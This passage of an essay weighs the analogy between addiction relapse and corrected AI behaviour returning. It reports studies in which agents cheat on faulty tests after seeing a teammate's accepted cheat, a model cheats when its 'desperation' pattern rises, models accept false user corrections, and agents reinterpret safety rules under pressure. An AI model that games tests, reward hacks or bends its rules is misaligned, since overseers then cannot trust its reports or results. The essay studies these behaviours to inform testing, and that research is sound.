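Other agents can have an even larger effect than pressure. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

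Vaid's experiments show that what an agent sees can change its behaviour greatly without any change to its weights. They don't show a corrected disposition returning, because Vaid used released models and did not retrain them. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The agents may have copied the cheat because they took the word "accepted" as permission, or because they learned from it how to pass a test that correct code always failed. The evidence supports both explanations. Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat marked as accepted than the same cheat marked as rejected. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

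Honest teammates could reduce the copying. In one experiment, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. The warning worked much less well once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, and 82% of agents then cheated.

The cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the carry-over therefore seems to have depended on the text of the earlier conversation. A developer could remove much of it by starting a new conversation, but this would not remove behaviour that training had built into the weights.

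## Where the comparison between addiction and AI models fails

The return of corrected behaviour in AI models looks enough like relapse to suggest an argument:

1. In people and animals, treatment often leaves the old response in place, and certain triggers bring it back.
2. Fine-tuning can also change what a model does without removing what earlier training taught it.
3. The triggers that matter in people are therefore good places to look for triggers in models.

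The comparison between addiction and AI models is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes such arguments as starting from known similarities between two things and concluding that a further feature of the first plausibly belongs to the second too. These arguments vary widely in quality. In 1785, Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that living creatures inhabited other planets because, like Earth, those planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this.

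"Plausible" can mean "somewhat probable" or only "worth investigating". The argument about AI models makes its conclusion plausible only in the second sense. Similarly, Schaumann's observations of mice gave him a reason to test for pain relief, but he needed those tests to find out whether the drug worked.

### Testing the steps

The first premise, that relapse comes from a learned response that survived treatment, is well supported in rats, which can start pressing a lever again after 20 sessions of extinction. It is less certain for people, because friends, unemployment and the price of heroin also affect whether someone relapses, and none of these is a learned response. Daniel never went through extinction, so his relapse doesn't show that extinction failed.

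In some experiments, retraining leaves some of a model's old behaviour in place, but the amount varies widely. Retraining removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misbehaviour, but in some tests it left much more in models that had learned to reward hack.

The step to the conclusion is the weakest. The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things from the relations within each of them, such as cause and effect. A similarity between Daniel and a language model is informative only if it involves whatever makes the trigger work in Daniel. This has to be checked for each trigger:

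| Trigger in people or animals | Nearest counterpart in a model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Drug cues | A prompt that resembles the data that taught the behaviour | Good |
| Old settings | The format or type of task in which the model learned the behaviour | Good |
| A small dose of the drug | An example of the old behaviour in the prompt | Uncertain |
| Stress | Threats, deadlines or repeated failure | Poor |
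| Time without the drug | None while the weights stay fixed | None |

Even where the comparison fits well, it can't be used to estimate probabilities. For example, the share of patients who relapse within a year can't be used to predict how often a corrected model will misbehave.

### Cues, settings and doses

The comparison works best for cues and old settings because, in both addiction and AI models, learning ties a response to the circumstances where the learning happened. A rat that learned to press a lever in one room may press it again when it returns there, and a model that learned to misbehave while writing code may misbehave again when a prompt looks like code.

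The comparison is imperfect even for cues. A drug cue usually has an obvious history, such as twenty years of drinking beer after hearing a bottle cap click. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, some instructions that revived a bad persona meant the opposite of the one used in training, and nothing in addiction research would lead a tester to try such opposites.

Research on renewal does suggest a useful experiment, in which researchers could teach a model a bad habit in code, correct it in ordinary chat, then test the model in code and in a third format, such as legal letters. If the habit returned only in code, the old setting would have triggered it. If it also returned in legal letters, the correction probably worked only in chat.

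When Luo and colleagues put old material into the prompts of their small models, the suppressed output did not return. In rats, by contrast, a small dose of a drug revives drug seeking. The agents that copied a teammate's cheat don't show whether an example of the old behaviour can revive it in a retrained model, because nobody had retrained those agents.

### Stress without stress hormones

In rats, electric shocks to the feet revive drug seeking partly through two stress chemicals, corticotropin-releasing factor and noradrenaline. Language models have no known counterpart to either chemical, so the rat experiments give little reason to expect that pressure in a prompt will revive a corrected behaviour.

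Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes the nearest thing to stress in an AI model. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each. When the model was given a programming task it couldn't solve honestly, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and faded once the cheat passed the tests. Cheating became more common when the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern and less common when they strengthened the "calm" one.

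The experiments on the model resemble those in which researchers injected CRF into rats or blocked it, and they are good evidence that the desperation pattern affects behaviour. But such patterns mostly reflect the text the model is reading or writing at that moment, so they aren't a lasting mood. The experiments on the model also did not test whether desperation revives something that retraining had removed. Anthropic adds that the results don't show whether the model feels anything.

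Pressure can also affect people and models in opposite ways. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) asked people and models to play an employee who must follow a company rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior. When people stood to gain personally, such as through a bonus, the share of their decisions that broke the rule rose from 10.9% to 20.1%. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it only 0.6% to 4.0% of the time under the same pressure. Two models that often broke rules without this incentive did so less when they stood to gain. Nobody received a real bonus, and the models date from 2025, but the results show that predicting a model's behavior from people's can be badly wrong. Under most other kinds of pressure, models' choices were closer to people's.

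### Time and fixed weights

Incubation and spontaneous recovery both need something to change while nothing is being taught. A rat's brain changes during 60 days in its cage. A model's weights don't change between prompts, so the same prompt has the same chance of producing a bad answer after 60 days as on the first day. (A date in the prompt could make a difference, but it would then be a cue.)

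A model can still learn within a prompt, and Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, examined whether that kind of learning shows spontaneous recovery. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier parts of a text. In a simplified version called linear attention, the model keeps a running memory and updates it with each new item. One update rule is mathematically identical to the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal learning. For a single cue, it amounts to

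change in V = β(λ − V)

V is how strongly the cue predicts the outcome, λ is 1 if the outcome follows and 0 if it doesn't, and β is the learning rate. If V starts at 1 and β is 0.3, eight presentations of the cue alone reduce V to 0.7⁸, or about 0.06. Any number of unrelated items after that leaves V unchanged.

Psychologists found the Rescorla-Wagner equation inadequate for animals because extinguished responses return. The equation exactly describes memory in these simplified AI models, so an extinguished response does not return in them.

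Qiao proved this for three update rules: the error-correcting one above, one that only adds up pairings, and one that adds them up but also lets them fade. The proof applies to a single memory and assumes that later items share no features with the extinguished cue. It doesn't cover models with several layers or models that use softmax attention, the standard kind of attention.

Qiao also tested 60 small trained models with one or two layers. The largest average recovery in any setting was 0.29% of the original response. In one type of model, recovery first appeared to be about 8%, but nearly all of it disappeared with better controls, including a comparison with a cue that the model had never seen. These results concern memory within a prompt, so they don't show what further training does to the weights.

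Something a little like spontaneous recovery can happen during a conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied models that knew a fact but accepted a user's false correction. In 47 such conversations, a small Llama model gave the right answer 24 times when asked again immediately and 33 times when asked after five neutral exchanges. The older knowledge returned more often once the false claim was further back in the conversation. The older answer was correct in this case, but a safety instruction at the start of a long conversation might lose its effect in the same way, which would be worth testing.

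### What memory, long tasks and further training change

Some AI systems save notes from one conversation and add them to later prompts, so a bad answer could influence later answers without any change to the model's weights. In Vaid's experiments, though, agents given a previous agent's notes picked up little of its cheating.

During long tasks, failures and restrictions can pile up. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) points out that two agents running on the same model can therefore face very different pressure. An agent may still reason fluently and refer to its safety rules while reinterpreting them to finish the task. The accumulated failures and restrictions make a long task more like a bad month than a single footshock, although the paper says the pressure is not a psychological state of the model.

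Further training matters most because it changes the weights. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned one language, then another, and later relearned the first faster than comparison models did, much as animals can quickly relearn an extinguished response. But the effect depends on the content of the training. Some harmless training brings back old answers, while Luo and colleagues' longer training gradually removed old patterns. Neither result resembles incubation, which happens without further training.

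### Rewards, copies and resets

A drug rewards the person who takes it. When Daniel drinks a beer, he again experiences alcohol following a cue, the bottle cap, and the experiment in which smokers lapsed on purpose suggests that one lapse can help cause a relapse. A deployed model is not normally trained on its own bad answers, so a lapse in one conversation doesn't make the next conversation riskier.

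The comparison with a drug becomes much closer when training rewards the model for the unwanted behavior. This can happen if a company trains the model on answers that users rated highly, and those users liked a flattering falsehood. It can also happen during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating.

Researchers also can't send Daniel back to the moment before his friend suggested a beer to see what he would have done without the invitation. They can do something close to this with a model. Dutta and colleagues saved 46 conversations at the point where the Llama model accepted a false correction, then continued each one in several ways. The model gave the right answer 16 times with the full conversation and 42 times when they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral reply. The same change made no clear difference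 to the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested.

This is much stronger evidence about causes than patients' memories or even real-time records. Researchers can also test a model thousands of times without losing the worst cases, whereas addiction studies lose them when participants drop out or die.

Resetting a conversation is also a remedy that doctors don't have, but it can lose useful evidence. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that started fresh conversations whenever a model changed its answer, and accepted an answer only if those conversations produced the same one. The rule removed the few false answers that had persisted in one set of 200 cases. In another set, where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 of 200 to none because the fresh conversations didn't include the user's evidence.

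### A million prompts

Suppose a company corrects GPT-4o with 10,000 benign examples, as Dubiński and colleagues did, and users then send it a million prompts containing the coding cue. At the measured rate of 0.41%, about 4,100 answers would be misaligned.

This figure shows the possible scale of the problem but is a poor forecast. It is based on about ten bad answers out of 2,400, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 2,000 to 8,000 per million prompts. Two of the eight test questions also accounted for most of the misbehaviour. If they accounted for all of it, about 1.6% of the answers to them were bad, so a million prompts like those two would produce about 16,000 bad answers and a million like the other six would produce none.

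Daniel relapsed in the clinical sense when he went back to drinking every day, but no copy of the model has. Each copy has the same weights after its bad answer as before, and the answer's influence may end with the conversation. A relapse curve would therefore be no use to the company. It still needs to know how often bad answers occur and how serious they are, because the users who received them could be harmed.

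If a model gives bad answers to 0.41% of prompts with the cue, a test of 100 independent prompts has about a one in three chance of producing at least one bad answer. With 1,000 prompts, the chance is about 98%.

### Should researchers drop the comparison?

The best case for dropping the comparison is that researchers don't need it. Earlier experiments on models showed that prompts resembling the training data matter, which is reason enough to test with them. Words like "craving" and "relapse" invite people to imagine a model struggling with temptation. The comparison can also give false reassurance. Years of abstinence are a good sign in a former heroin user, but a year of good answers to ordinary prompts doesn't make a model any safer when a prompt contains the cue.

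Analogies can also misdirect research for a long time. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light they emit for musical patterns, until quantum theory provided a different explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a misleading analogy can become entrenched as researchers produce data to fit it. Someone convinced that models relapse might call every bad answer a relapse without checking whether a model that never learned the habit would give the same answer.

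The comparison can be useful without being accurate in every respect. Addiction research suggests testing a correction in a format used neither to train the behaviour nor to correct it, after a delay, and after brief re-exposure to the old behaviour. A negative result would also be informative. Anthropic argues that refusing to use human psychology has a drawback, because models learn from human writing and develop internal patterns that reflect it. A model may have learned from stories that people under stress return to old habits, and may imitate them. That would be a reason to test whether stress brings back a model's old behaviour, even though people and models share no mechanism for it.

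This reply justifies borrowing ideas for experiments, but Anthropic's argument supports drawing on psychology in general more than on addiction research in particular. If a test on a model contradicts what happens in people, researchers should trust the test as evidence about the model.
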